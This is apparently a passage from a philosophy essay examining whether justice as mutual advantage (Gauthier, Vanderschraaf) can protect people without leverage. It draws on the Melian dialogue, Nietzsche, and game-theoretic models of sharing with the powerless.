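Gauthier admitted that a people with better technology will often be able to violate the proviso and then get the other side to accept the result. Suppose colonists seize fields that gave another people 50 a year, leaving them with 20. Hiring these people to work the fields would bring the colonists an extra 10 before wages. If the dispossessed refuse any deal that does not restore their 50, the colonists will keep the land and do without their labour. Both sides would be better off if the dispossessed worked for a wage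 of 5. Gauthier advises people in this position to accept. He called this acquiescence, to distinguish it from compliance with terms that respect the proviso.

Gauthier argues that technology makes people better at achieving their ends, and so amounts in a sense to superior rationality. His argument for the proviso assumes that the parties are equally rational, and he conceded that differences in technology undermine this assumption. Hume thought Europeans were mistaken in believing themselves so superior to Native Americans that justice did not apply. On Gauthier's account, the argument for restraint weakens to the extent that such a belief is true.

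### Whom the theory leaves out

Gauthier was open about the consequences for those who can offer nothing. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne, quoted in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, calls his position a hard line. Under it, animals, children, severely disabled people and future generations are not parties to the agreement, because they offer able-bodied adults nothing that those adults cannot get unilaterally.

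The word "unilaterally" shows that these beings are excluded because they cannot withhold what others want from them, not because they are useless. A plough horse is very useful to a farmer, but he can get its work with a harness and a whip, so he doesn't need its agreement. The same is true of a human being whom others can easily force to work.

People with a little to offer may also be left out of the bargain. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, points out that inclusion depends on whether it leaves the others with a net gain. Including a man who can produce 5 and needs 20 to stay alive would leave the others 15 worse off. He may also be unable to threaten anyone, in which case they lose nothing by excluding him. The philosopher Eva Kittay has argued that the exclusion also affects carers, since contractors who leave out dependent people will tend to underestimate the needs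 of those who look after them.

Hume held that we at least owe his creatures gentle treatment, but Gauthier's theory has no separate duties of humanity to protect those whom justice leaves out. Under his theory, someone who pities a disabled stranger has a reason to help him, but someone who feels no pity does nothing wrong by leaving him to starve.

### Carlsmith's objection

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that a theory of this kind permits any treatment of people who are weak enough and whom nobody powerful loves. He imagines two men, Big and Little, who can each produce one happy day for himself or two for the other. If they produce days for each other, both get two. But Big can also get three happy days by burning Little alive. If Big cares only about himself, he does better by burning Little than by cooperating with him, and Gauthier's theory gives him no reason not to. If Little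 could give him only 1.1 days, Big would burn him for 1.2, and if Little could give nothing, Big would burn him for any gain.

Carlsmith considers several ways to save Little. The proviso does not help, because Big has no wish to cooperate with him. A powerful altruist might step in, but Little's safety would then depend on whether one happened to be around. Big might have agreed to spare Little without knowing which of the two he would be. But Gauthier's bargainers know who they are, and Big would need a reason to honour an agreement he would have made only in a situation he was never in. Gauthier's own bargain is hypothetical too, so the same difficulty affects his account of people who do have something to offer. Gauthier replied in 2013 that keeping to such terms brings society as near as possible to a voluntary association, but a man like Big need not want that.

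People can also be weak in judgement. In the formula, people who are easy to fool have a high *q*, and cheating them is advantageous. Carlsmith observes that someone might therefore have moral status in relation to a clumsy swindler but not a skilled one.

A defender of Gauthier can fairly say that none of this makes cruelty rational for people who dislike it. Most people would be horrified to burn a man for an extra day's happiness, and Gauthier's theory allows them to act on that horror. He also thought that people who cooperate successfully come to care about their partners for their own sake. But this affection grows out of cooperation, so it doesn't protect anyone who never had the chance to cooperate. And Little's complaint is that Big would wrong him by burning him, however Big feels about it. Carlsmith concludes that Gauthier has described cooperation, which accounts for a good deal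 of everyday moral life but is not enough to protect the weak from the strong.

### Gauthier's defence

Gauthier anticipated that readers would find his conclusions repugnant. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* quotes his 1986 reply that we should trust theory over intuition. In his view, a reader whose moral intuitions conflict with his theory should ask "what weight such an objection can have" if morality is to belong to the theory of rational choice.

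This view has some merit. Moral intuitions have changed greatly over time, and people have had confident intuitions in favour of slavery. Gauthier was also addressing a sceptic who wants to know why he should be moral at all, and telling the sceptic that almost everyone feels he should be would be no use.

Gauthier's argument is conditional on morality coming out of rational choice. Someone who accepts that premise should perhaps give up the belief that Big would wrong Little, but one can equally well keep the belief and reject the premise. The argument gives no reason to prefer either response, and most people are more certain that burning Little would be wrong than they are of any theory of rationality. To show that the intuition carries no weight, Gauthier would need independent grounds for thinking that only rational choice could support a moral claim.

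### Whether the proviso smuggles in morality

Gauthier's reply would also be stronger if his theory made no moral assumptions, but Peter Vanderschraaf, who has developed his own theory of justice as mutual advantage, argues that it makes some. In a passage Eriksson quotes, he says the proviso already contains too much of the morality that the agreement was supposed to produce. Secure property is one of the main things people gain by agreeing to rules, so it belongs to the cooperative surplus, not the starting point. In Vanderschraaf's view, Gauthier has in effect assumed Lockean natural rights.

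Gauthier could answer that the proviso is a practical condition for a lasting agreement. Farmers who promised tribute under threat would stop delivering it as soon as the raiders grew weak, so raiders who want reliable partners have reason to offer better terms. This explains why both sides might prefer terms that the farmers would keep willingly, but not why those terms must start from what the farmers would have had if the raiders did not exist. A self-interested farmer who expects to lose 30 sacks will accept a deal that takes 25, and raiders who can go on collecting have no reason to give up their advantage before bargaining.

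Other critics have found moral assumptions elsewhere in the theory. Lehning suggests that people should first have had to agree on the rights themselves, and adds that Gauthier gives everyone equal bargaining skill while allowing their other talents to differ. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, argues that Gauthier's account of full rationality requires people to pursue mutual advantage even where it conflicts with their own, and so assumes impartiality instead of deriving it. She reports that by 1993 Gauthier had abandoned several key points of his own book.

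Without the proviso, the raiders' tribute would be just, and justice would become a division according to threat advantage, which Rawls said it could not be. Gauthier avoids this by relying on the proviso, a moral premise that still leaves out the village because it covers only people with whom others want to cooperate. He could extend the proviso to everyone, but he would then be asserting that the villagers have rights against the town without showing that the town gains anything by respecting them.

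## The reply that outsiders have more leverage than they seem to

Gauthier would not have to extend his proviso if the villagers could hurt the town. A contractarian can accept that people owe restraint only to those who can make them worse off, and argue that almost everyone can. The village lacks leverage only because the example is set up that way. Real villages usually have some, if only because even the weakest can find allies, as Hobbes saw. If that is generally true, contractarianism leaves out far fewer people than its critics think.

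### The Melian dialogue

In 416 BCE, Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers to Melos, a small island colonised by Sparta. Melos had stayed neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta until Athenian raids drove it into open hostility. In *The Melian-Athenian Dialogue*, the historian Thucydides presents the negotiations before the siege. He was in exile at the time and probably composed much of the wording himself, so the dialogue is better evidence of the arguments open to each side than of what the envoys said.

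The Athenians refuse at the start to discuss justice. They say justice depends on equal power to compel, and that otherwise "the strong do what they have the power to do". The Melians object but accept this restriction, and try to show that destroying them would harm Athens.

The Melians begin with the possibility that Athens will one day lose. They say that everyone benefits if people in danger can expect fair treatment, and that Athens has as much at stake as anyone because its fall would bring terrible vengeance. The Athenians answer that they have little to fear from a power like Sparta, which also rules others. Their own subjects would be more dangerous, but Athens is willing to take that risk.

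The Melians are in effect offering Athens insurance. Suppose a city has a one in ten chance of losing a war, and would lose 1,000 if the victors destroyed it. The city should give up 15 to spare a weak neighbour if this lowers the chance that the victors would destroy the city after a defeat by more than 15 percentage points. Athens could reasonably doubt that sparing Melos would make that much difference to enemies who had their own reasons for mercy or revenge.

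The Melians then ask to remain neutral. The Athenians refuse because their subjects believe that states stay independent only because they are strong. If Athens left a weak island alone, its subjects would conclude that Athens was afraid. Concern for reputation can therefore count against mercy. The Athenians are more worried that leniency might encourage revolts than that cruelty might alarm neutral states.

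The Melians reply that neutrals who see what happens to Melos will expect to be next, and will turn against Athens. The Athenians think that the mainland states feel secure and will be slow to take precautions. They are more afraid of independent islanders and resentful subjects, who might act recklessly, so the Melians' ability to cause trouble becomes a reason to conquer them.

Finally, the Melians count on help from Sparta, which they say would lose its friends' trust if it abandoned its own colonists. The Athenians reply that self-interest makes states cautious, and that the Spartans are unlikely to cross a sea that Athens controls. Athens offers to let the Melians keep their land if they join its alliance and pay tribute. So the Melians did have some leverage, because Athens preferred a tribute-paying island to a siege. But it was only enough to let them survive as a subject state, and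 they wanted to stay independent.

The Melians refused the terms and held out until winter, twice capturing part of the siege wall, but Sparta did not come to help them. After some of their people betrayed them, they surrendered unconditionally. The Athenians killed the men of military age, sold the women and children as slaves, and later sent 500 settlers to the island. Because Athens could resettle Melos, it did not need the Melians to make use of the land.

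### What later happened to Athens

Three years after the siege of Melos, Athens lost an entire expedition in Sicily. Thucydides reports in his *History of the Peloponnesian War* that neutral states felt they should join the war against Athens even if uninvited, since Athens would probably have attacked them if it had won in Sicily. Athens's subjects were eager to revolt. This resembles what the Melians had predicted, but the neutrals were thinking of Sicily rather than Melos, and they also expected the war to be short. They turned on Athens once it looked weak, which was too late to help Melos.

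In 405 BCE, the Spartan admiral Lysander defeated the Athenian fleet. Xenophon writes in *Hellenica* that nobody in Athens slept the night the news arrived, because the Athenians expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and several other peoples. Lysander gathered as many of the surviving Melians as he could and gave them back their island. Under siege, the Athenians saw no way to escape the treatment they had inflicted on small states "not in retaliation, but in wantonness and unjustly".

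Athens surrendered in 404 BC. Xenophon's account of the peace talks, which the website Livius reproduces in *Xenophon on the surrender of Athens*, says that Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy the city, but Sparta refused to enslave people who had done so much for Greece in its time of greatest danger. Athens had to pull down its long walls, give up all but twelve ships and follow Sparta in war.

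The Melians were right that Athens could fall and that other Greeks would want revenge, but the Athenians were right that Sparta would be lenient. Sparta's stated reason was Athens's past service to Greece, and the peace terms also made Athens an obedient ally of Sparta. Nothing in this account suggests that sparing Melos would have made Athens safer in 404. But the Athenians could not have known in 416 that Corinth and Thebes would fail to get their way.

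The massacre also damaged Athens's reputation. More than seventy years later, the Athenian orator Isocrates, in *Panathenaicus*, was still answering people who reproached Athens for it. He argued, without denying that Athens had done wrong, that the heroes his critics admired had destroyed more and greater cities. By then the men who had ordered the massacre were dead, so this lasting disgrace can have done little to deter them.

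### Nietzsche on the rights of the weaker

Friedrich Nietzsche thought the Athenian envoys were right about where justice comes from. In *Human, All Too Human* (1878), he argued that justice begins between parties of roughly equal power. When neither side can clearly win and a fight would only damage both, they come to an understanding, and each gives what the other values more. He described revenge and gratitude as exchanges too. Nine years later, in *On the Genealogy of Morality*, he referred readers to this passage and called equilibrium the presupposition of all contracts, and so of all law.

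In the next section of the earlier book, Nietzsche extended the idea to unequal parties. A besieged city that cannot win can still threaten to burn itself down. The besieger wants the city intact, so it has something to gain by offering terms and keeping them. Similarly, a slave can have limited rights against his master because the master loses something if the slave is no longer useful to him. Nietzsche concluded that the weaker party has rights as far as its power extends, then corrected this to as far as others *believe* its power extends.

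The correction matters because leverage deters people only if they know about it, and a convincing bluff deters them even with no leverage behind it. But revealing leverage can destroy it. If a villager shows the miners which bridge he could bring down to close their road, they can guard the bridge.

### Alliances and willing cooperation

Sabotage of the kind Nietzsche describes takes little strength, because it is easier to burn a city than to defend it. Other kinds of leverage depend on what third parties do. An unknown Greek author of about Thucydides's time imagined a man whose body nothing could hurt, and argued that even he would be safe only if he sided with the law, because otherwise the multitude would unite and overcome him by skill or force (*The Anonymus Iamblichi*, translated by Wolfsdorf, 2021). On this view, Glaucon's strong man, who supposedly has no reason to join the compact,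 would be making a mistake by staying out.

But the author says that people would unite against him *through their respect for law*. He adds that tyrants come to power only when the people have abandoned law and justice. The threat of an alliance may therefore depend on people who already care about justice. If so, the threat can help enforce a rule against harming the weak, but it can't fully explain why people have such a rule.

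Outsiders can also find allies within the stronger party. Hume, for example, remarked that women won their share of rights by dividing the men who oppressed them.

Someone without allies may still be worth more as a willing partner than as a victim. Suppose a conqueror can take 40 a year from a city by force but must spend 25 on a garrison, while a contented city would pay 30 and need no garrison. The conqueror would net 15 by force and 30 by consent, so he would gain by making any concession that cost him less than 15.

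The Athenians debated a case like this in 427 BCE, after Mytilene, an allied city on Lesbos, had revolted and surrendered. They first voted to kill all its men and enslave the women and children, then met again the next day to reconsider. A speaker named Diodotus argued for sparing the common people. In Thucydides' account, he said that the common people in every subject city were friendly to Athens, and that those in Mytilene had handed over the city as soon as they had weapons. If Athens killed them, he argued, it would lose its supporters in any future revolt. Like the envoys at Melos eleven years later, Diodotus set justice aside, saying it was more useful for the empire to put up with injustice than to kill people whom Athens had an interest in keeping alive.

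The Assembly narrowly reversed its decision, although it still executed those it considered most responsible for the revolt. This is better evidence for the value of willing cooperation than anything that happened at Melos, but it is not decisive. Thucydides also says the Athenians had begun to regret the cruelty of their decree before the second debate, and that regret, rather than Diodotus's argument, may have persuaded some of those who voted for mercy.

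### What a threat is worth

Suppose a strong party holds 100 and a weak party holds nothing, but the weak party can destroy *c* of the strong party's goods at a cost of *k* to itself. If they fight, the strong party ends up with 100 − *c* and the weak party with −*k*. If they avoid a fight, the full 100 remains. They therefore gain *c* + *k* between them by avoiding it. If they divide this gain equally, the weak party gets

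−*k* + (*c* + *k*)/2 = (*c* − *k*)/2

and the strong party keeps the rest of the 100.

If *c* is 40 and *k* is 10, a fight would leave the strong party with 60 and the weak party with −10. Avoiding it saves 50, which they split equally, so the strong party gets 85 and the weak party gets 15. If *c* is only 10, a fight would cost both sides the same, and the weak party gets nothing. If *c* is smaller than *k*, the formula gives the weak party a negative amount, but it can do better by not fighting, so it again gets nothing.

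The weak party's share therefore depends on how much more damage it can do than it would suffer. A very poor party can get a good deal if it can do damage with little harm to itself, but a party that would ruin itself to cause slight damage gets nothing, however badly the other side treats it.

### Whether the threat is credible

The formula assumes that the weak party would carry out its threat. But once the strong party has refused to pay, the weak party loses 10 by fighting and gains nothing. A strong party that is sure the weak party is purely self-interested will therefore refuse, like the proposer in the ultimatum game who offers almost nothing. A strong party that is unsure should pay 15 to avoid losing 40 only if it thinks the chance of a fight is greater than three in eight.

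A weak party's threat is more believable if the party is known for its pride or temper, or if it must deal with other strong parties later and would be harmed by a reputation for bluffing. The threat is also more believable if the party has nothing left to lose. People who expect a massacre give up very little by burning their city, so their *k* is close to zero and the formula would give them 20 instead of 15. The besieger can weaken this threat by offering terms that leave them something worth keeping, as Athens did at Melos. Desperation therefore protects people best against the worst treatment. The villagers might fight if the town came to kill them, but they would have more to lose by fighting over a polluted river.

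Some leverage does not require the weak party to threaten anything. The neutrals who turned on Athens after Sicily acted to protect themselves, and would have done so whether or not the Melians were willing to sacrifice anything.

### Rewards for making threats

If threats determine what people are owed, people have a reason to arm themselves. Suppose the weak party is unarmed and can spend 5 on the means to destroy 40. It gets 15 from the bargain and is 10 better off, although the two sides together are 5 worse off than if it had not armed. If it could destroy 80 with the same loss to itself, its share would rise to 35, while a neighbour that had never threatened anyone would get nothing.

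The formula also makes no distinction between resisting mistreatment and extortion. The weak party gets 15 whether it is demanding compensation for a ruined river or is a gang threatening to burn the granary of someone who had never harmed it. Without something like Gauthier's proviso, this reply protects outsiders only by letting them take whatever they can get by threats.

### The motive to remove leverage

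The strong party also has a reason to get rid of the threat. In the example, it pays off the weak party with 15 and keeps 85. If it could disarm the weak party for 5, it would keep 95 and the weak party would get nothing. The weak party then cannot hold out for more than 5, even though it could destroy 40, because the strong party would rather disarm it than pay more.

Outsiders who are still acquiring leverage may be in more danger than those who have none. Thucydides says that the people of Mytilene were still building ships, walls and harbour defences, and waiting for archers and grain, when informers told Athens of their plans. Athens tried to talk them out of it, then sent forty ships to strike first. Envoys from Mytilene told the Spartans that Athens had planned ahead in the same way with its other allies, leading the stronger states against the weaker ones and keeping the strong until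 last, when they would have nobody to help them.

A defender can reply that disarming people is often expensive and may provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. It is also hard to take away someone's willingness to cooperate without losing the benefits of their cooperation. These points favour leverage from withholding cooperation over leverage from threatening harm. But they do not help people whose only protection is a weapon that the other side can easily destroy.

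### Caution and obligation

Even great leverage may show only that others should be careful with outsiders. A hiker who meets a bear on a narrow path has good reason to back away, but that reason disappears if he is safely inside a car. He may owe the bear decent treatment, but nobody would say he has a duty to give it the path because it could hurt him. The Melians' arguments from self-interest seem to give Athens the same kind of reason to leave them alone, one that applies only if attacking them is too dangerous.

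Caution also gives a strange account of what went wrong at Melos. It implies that the Athenians were foolish if they misjudged the risks, but made no mistake if they judged them correctly, in which case the Melians could complain only of bad luck in their enemies. Xenophon's Athenians, however, thought they had treated small states *unjustly*. They may have admitted this only because they were afraid. If so, fear made them notice a wrong they had already done, much as the villagers' gunboat made the town council notice a duty it may already have had.

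A strict contractarian will say that the objection assumes too much, because an obligation could be based on nothing more than a good enough reason for caution. The comparison with the bear is also incomplete. A bear cannot agree to leave hikers alone if they leave it alone, but Athens and Melos could have made a treaty, and each could then have blamed the other for breaking it. This point is fair for parties who have made a treaty, but leverage gave Athens only a possible reason to make one, and Athens decided not to.

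### How a truce can become a right

Defenders' best answer is that such treaties, once they have lasted for some time, can create rights that no longer depend on the threat of retaliation. Suppose two fishing towns can each burn the other's boats, and agree on a boundary across their bay. At first, each town keeps to its side because the other is watching. After thirty years, neither bothers to patrol. Fishermen who stray across the line apologise and give back their catch, and parents teach their children that fishing there is stealing. If one town then loses the means to burn boats, the other may still respect the boundary, because both towns now recognise each other's right to its side of the bay.

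Nietzsche thought this change happens because people forget why they first adopted just behaviour, while generations of children learn to admire and imitate it, until it seems unselfish. He meant this to make morality look less noble, but a contractarian can use it to explain how self-interested people could come to have duties that remain after their fears are gone. It also fits Hume's observation that people extend general rules beyond the cases that gave rise to them.

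The stronger town could still ask why it should keep the boundary now that breaking it is safe. Its own habits, and the expectation the weaker town has relied on for thirty years, give it some reason to keep it. But people can recognise rights that nobody really has, as slave-owning societies recognised masters' rights over slaves. The boundary's history explains why the towns treat it as binding, but a further argument would be needed to show that it is binding.

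Fear does not always turn into respect, either. Mytilene revolted against Athens after about fifty years as its ally. Its envoys said that fear had held the alliance together more than friendship, and that whichever side first thought it could break the alliance unpunished was sure to do so. They were trying to justify the revolt and win Spartan help, so they had reason to exaggerate. They also said that real friendship between communities requires each to believe in the other's honesty. Fear may keep two parties at peace long enough for such trust to develop, but it did not develop between Athens and Mytilene in those years.

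The process also needs a truce to begin with, and the mining town has no reason to make one with the village.

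## Whether rules of mutual advantage can protect people who have no leverage

A contractarian who grants that the villagers have no leverage can accept, as Gauthier did for others with nothing to offer, that justice does not cover them. Peter Vanderschraaf tried to avoid that conclusion by answering the vulnerability objection, the charge that justice as mutual advantage gives nothing to people who can neither contribute nor threaten. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, and at greater length in his book *Strategic Justice* (2019), he argued that self-interested people could adopt rules that also protect those who can do nothing for them.

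### The contribution requirement

Vanderschraaf argues that the objection assumes a contribution requirement, a rule that only those who add to the cooperative surplus may share in it. Defenders of mutual advantage have usually assumed this rule too. But it does not follow from Vanderschraaf's conditions for a system of justice, as Eriksson sets them out. These require that people's interests partly conflict, that contributors do better under the rules than they would without any, and that each person expects to receive the benefits if she keeps the rules and to lose them if she breaks them.

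A man who has been unconscious since birth neither keeps the rules nor breaks them. He cannot pursue his interests, so he cannot hold back from pursuing them. The conditions leave open whether he gets a share. A society could adopt the contribution requirement and exclude him, or require contributions only from people who can make them and include him.

If people don't have to contribute to receive the benefits of justice, mutual advantage alone does not determine who else should receive them. Vanderschraaf concluded in 2011 that the real danger for the theory was being too inclusive, because a society might then have to extend these benefits to embryos and some nonhuman creatures.

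### The provider–recipient game

Vanderschraaf constructed an indefinitely repeated game to show that selfish people could share with those who have nothing to give. In each round, members of a community meet new partners at random. One partner, the provider, produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the other. An active recipient can accept or reject the offer, and rejecting it destroys the good for both, as in the ultimatum game. An inactive recipient can do nothing, as in the dictator game. Roles change at random, so a provider may be inactive in the next round, but some members may be inactive all their lives.

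A provider becomes guilty by offering less than half to an innocent partner. Providers should offer half to anyone innocent and nothing to anyone guilty. Active recipients should reject any offer from a guilty provider, however generous.

Suppose Anna meets Ben, who is inactive, and keeps the whole good. Ben cannot enforce the rule against this himself, but Carl and Dora later do. When Anna next provides, she meets Carl, who is active and rejects her offer. When she later falls ill, Dora gives her nothing.

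How much a person loses by cheating depends on how often people change roles. In a hypothetical community of a hundred people, ten can never produce anything. In each round, fifty of the others are providers, thirty are active recipients and ten are temporarily inactive. A whole good is worth 1 to the person who gets it. Half a good is worth √½, or about 0.71, because the first half meets more urgent needs.

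If providers share with everyone, each member gets 0.71 a round. A provider who keeps everything instead of sharing with an inactive partner gains 0.29 once, but is guilty from then on. After that, he gets something only when he is providing and meets another inactive person, which happens in two rounds out of nine. His average falls by 0.49 to 0.22 in every later round. With these numbers, cheating benefits him only if the chance of another round is below about 38 per cent.

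This enforcement needs a lot of cooperation from bystanders. They must find out who has cheated, although the victim may be unable to tell them, and they must be willing to punish the cheater at a loss to themselves. For example, if Anna offers Carl half, he gives up 0.71 by rejecting it. A selfish Carl would be tempted to accept, because under the rules as Eriksson describes them, making a stingy offer makes someone guilty but accepting a guilty provider's offer does not.

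Inactive people in the game also have third parties who will take their side, which the villagers lack. The mining town might build the pond if its trading partners would boycott any town that poisoned a powerless neighbour, but there are no other towns. Even if there were, they would need a reason to start the boycott.

### Expecting to be powerless oneself

In the game, that reason is that everyone who provides will sometimes be inactive, most simply when asleep. A sleeping man can neither contribute nor retaliate, but as *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* points out, very few societies hold that he loses his claims to justice each night. Because everyone sleeps, everyone gains from a rule that protects sleepers.

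Vanderschraaf's game extends this reasoning to illness and other periods of helplessness. In the example, members who are able to produce receive an average payoff of 0.56 a round if providers keep everything, 0.69 if providers share only with active recipients, and 0.71 if they share with everyone. Sharing helps by moving some goods to rounds in which a person would otherwise have nothing, not by creating more of them. If half a good were worth only half as much as a whole one, these members would do better if providers shared only with active recipients.

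Vanderschraaf also considered a provider unlucky enough to meet only inactive recipients. Eriksson reports that she still does better under a rule of sharing with everyone than under a rule of sharing only with active recipients, if she is inactive more than 0.2929 of the time. Eriksson does not give the derivation, but the number equals 1 − √½, which suggests that it comes from the same square-root values as in the example.

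Let *p* be the share of rounds in which this woman is inactive, and suppose she provides in all the others. If everyone shares, she gets √½ in every round, whether she is giving or receiving. If providers refuse inactive recipients, she gets 1 while she is providing and 0 while she is inactive, an average of 1 − *p*. Sharing is better for her if

√½ > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1 − √½ ≈ 0.2929

This is a reconstruction, and Vanderschraaf may have reached the figure another way. On this reading, the threshold depends on how much people mind going without, and it would rise to 0.5 if half a good were worth half as much as a whole one.

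A woman who lives to 85 and depends on others for her first eighteen years and her last seven is inactive for 29.4 per cent of her life, just above the threshold. But if she decides on the rules at thirty, nobody can take back the care she received as a child, and she can expect to be inactive for seven of her remaining 55 years, or about 13 per cent. With the same bad luck in partners, she would do better if providers refused inactive recipients. Insurance gives a selfish person a reason to protect the helpless only to the extent that she may still become helpless herself.

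The Melians made a similar appeal when they reminded the Athenians that Athens might fall one day. The Athenians thought the risk was worth taking. The miners have even less reason to be persuaded, because they will never live downstream.

### The sick workers' collection

Vanderschraaf's game adapts Sugden's model of a practice in some British working-class communities before the welfare state. When a member of a group was too sick to work, the others took up a collection for him. In the model, a worker who fails to contribute loses his good standing, and the others stop contributing for him until he has paid into a later collection. Sugden then adds people who can never contribute but whom the others always treat as in good standing. He finds that the practice can survive if there are not too many such people.

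Suppose one member of a group of ten is sick each week, and everyone else who can pay gives the sick member a shilling. If one of the ten can never pay, each contributor pays, on average, nine shillings over ten weeks and receives eight. He still benefits if a shilling is worth at least an eighth more to him when he is sick than when he is well. If five of the ten can never pay, he receives only four shillings for his nine, so a shilling must be worth more than twice as much to him when he is sick for him to benefit.

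Sugden doesn't think this makes the relationship between those who can contribute and those who can't mutually advantageous. If such practices grow out of private agreements between pairs of people, like two farmers helping each other with the harvest, nobody would make an agreement with a person who could never help in return. He thinks people would more naturally come to include those who can't contribute by reading a rule that all healthy members must contribute as binding only those who are able to. They might also think it inhumane to refuse those who aren't. Vanderschraaf took up the point in *Reply to critics* (2021), discussing how his theory might incorporate Hume's laws of humanity.

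### Excluding the permanently powerless

Eriksson accepts that the game can sustain sharing, but objects that selfish people have a better option. They could share with everyone *except* those who will never be active. In the community of a hundred, the average values per round would be:

| Rule for providers | Member who can produce | Member who never can |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.56 | 0 |
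| Share with active recipients only | 0.69 | 0 |
| Share with everyone | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Share with everyone except the permanently inactive | 0.74 | 0 |

Under the last rule, the ninety people who can produce keep their insurance against illness but stop sharing with the ten who will never repay them. Each of the ninety gains only 0.03 a round from this change, and the ten lose everything.

The others can exclude the ten only if they know who they are. If nobody could tell a lifelong disability from a temporary illness, providers would have to share with all inactive people or with none. Eriksson thinks the two are usually easy to tell apart. Selfish people might also agree to insure one another against disabling accidents, but someone disabled from birth has no healthy years in which to pay for that insurance.

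Vanderschraaf claims only that selfish people *can* settle on equal sharing, not that they will. This reply is stronger than Eriksson allows. Once everyone treats those who shortchange the ten as guilty, a provider will lose by shortchanging them, even if he would prefer a rule that excluded them. Similarly, a driver in Britain keeps to the left even if he would have chosen the right. An inclusive rule could therefore last a long time among selfish people.

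But all ninety would gain by changing the rule together, and nothing in the game stops them from announcing that shortchanging the ten is no longer wrong. As Eriksson says, the right system of punishment can sustain almost any behaviour. The ninety could even agree to punish people who *do* share with the ten, and the game does not explain why they would choose to punish those who refuse instead.

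She also accuses Vanderschraaf of the fault he found in Gauthier's proviso. In her view, requiring contributions only from those who can make them is a moral assumption that does not come from self-interest. Vanderschraaf could correctly answer that he has removed an assumption, since his conditions never included the contribution requirement. But somebody still has to decide whom the rule about guilt protects, and self-interest is a reason to leave the ten out.

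Eriksson is more hopeful about treating the theory as an explanation, which is how Vanderschraaf says he mainly intends it. She suggests that during human evolution, working out who would never recover may have taken more attention than it was worth, so people came to feel that they should share with anyone in need. This might explain why most people find it unjust to abandon the ten, but it doesn't establish whether that feeling is right now that the ten can be easily identified.

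### Impossible, not guaranteed or improbable

Chad Van Schoelandt's *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the charges that mutual advantage *cannot* protect people without leverage, that it is not *guaranteed* to, and that it *probably* won't. Whether Vanderschraaf has answered the vulnerability objection depends on which of these charges he has to answer.

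One counterexample is enough to answer the charge that rules of mutual advantage cannot protect people who have no leverage, and Vanderschraaf provides one. Eriksson's objection does not refute this example, because the ninety do better by sharing with everyone than by keeping everything, even if they would do better still by excluding the ten.

Van Schoelandt concedes that defenders of mutual advantage cannot guarantee protection, and says they must argue that a guarantee is too much to demand. No theory can guarantee that people will receive what they are owed. A contractualist cannot stop the town from dumping its waste, but she can say that the town wrongs the villagers by dumping it. If justice is whatever mutually advantageous rules a community has, and a community has settled on excluding the ten, then its members owe the ten nothing. A guarantee that the ten are owed something seems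 much more reasonable to demand than a guarantee that they will receive it.

A critic can make the same point by saying that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in every relevant situation, so finding some situations in which selfish people would show it is not enough. A strict contractarian can reply that this assumes a moral principle he has never accepted. This reply is harder for Vanderschraaf to give because, as Sugden notes, he considers it uncontroversial that a theory that denies the vulnerable all the advantages of justice is not a proper account of justice.

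The charge of improbability raises factual questions, which Van Schoelandt considers a promising subject for research. One is how many people are permanently powerless. If the community of a hundred had only one such person instead of ten, excluding her would gain the others about 0.003 a round each, and if identifying her took even slight effort, it would be pointless. The village is in a much worse position because everyone knows who lives downstream, and the town saves the whole price of the pond by ignoring them.

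### Counting other things as contributions

Another argument for including people who have no leverage is that some of them could contribute if others arranged things differently. This argument does not depend on anyone expecting to become powerless. For example, a man may be unable to work only because he cannot climb the stairs to his workplace. Suppose he needs 20 a year to live and could produce 35 if his employer installed a ramp. If the ramp costs 12 a year, including him leaves the others 3 better off. If it costs 18, they lose 3, and Eriksson observes that a theory of mutual advantage then gives them no reason to build it.

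Andreou (2017) argues in *Advantage, Restraint, and the Circumstances of Justice* that rules about who is entitled to what can benefit everyone even when people are not roughly equal in power. This weakens Hume's claim that justice requires such equality, but the argument covers only weak people whose inclusion is worth something to the strong.

Restraint can also count as a contribution. Eriksson gives the example of two musicians who each need quiet to practise, so each contributes by staying silent while the other plays. If leaving others in peace were enough to earn the same treatment, the villagers would qualify. But the town has no reason to give anything in return for restraint when the villagers could not harm it anyway. And a disabled person who cannot work would need food as well as peace.

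In *Justice through Trust*, Silvers and Francis (2005) argue that making a social contract is more like building trust than bargaining. They point out that before the nineteenth century, a contract could rest on a sufficient reason, such as concern for someone else, without each side getting something in return. On their view, people who cannot bargain can still trust others and be trusted. When they do, they strengthen a climate of trust that everyone relies on, even if they never directly repay the people who help them.

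They also object to treating justice mainly as a matter of dividing resources. In *Tennessee v. Lane*, a 2004 US Supreme Court case, one plaintiff, a wheelchair user, was jailed because he failed to crawl back up the courthouse stairs after a recess. A larger share of the surplus would not have given him the way into the courtroom that he needed.

Eriksson doubts that the trust disabled people add would be worth more to others than the resources they need, since able-bodied people can be trusting too. This is a good objection if disabled people are supposed to offer trust in exchange for those resources. Silvers and Francis want to replace bargaining, so their theory does not need to show that the exchange benefits others. But then it cannot show that self-interested bargainers would include everyone, which is what Vanderschraaf set out to show. It also seems to leave out people whose disabilities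 are so severe that they cannot trust anyone.

Other philosophers have suggested that dependent people contribute love. Eriksson objects that a person's food should not depend on making her provider feel loved, especially when he can mistreat her without risking his own share. Eriksson (2024) still thinks none of the replies to the vulnerability objection solves the problem.

### When contributors care about others

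Eriksson describes the people in Vanderschraaf's theory as purely self-interested, but Van Schoelandt quotes Vanderschraaf as saying that the theory does not presuppose only egoistic preferences. If some of the ninety care about the ten, including them may benefit everyone. Because the ten are few, each of the ninety gains only 0.03 a round from excluding them. Anyone who would mind their hunger more than that has a reason to share, so even a little sympathy can be enough.

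It may not reach everyone, though. Parents usually love a disabled child, but Eriksson points out that they may die before the child does, and not everyone finds friends or a partner to take their place. A theory that counts people's preferences as they are may have to count the unpleasant ones. The philosopher Michael Moehler, for instance, explicitly allows for envy and hatred in his work on mutual advantage. If enough miners hated the villagers, poisoning the river might be worth doing even if it saved no money.

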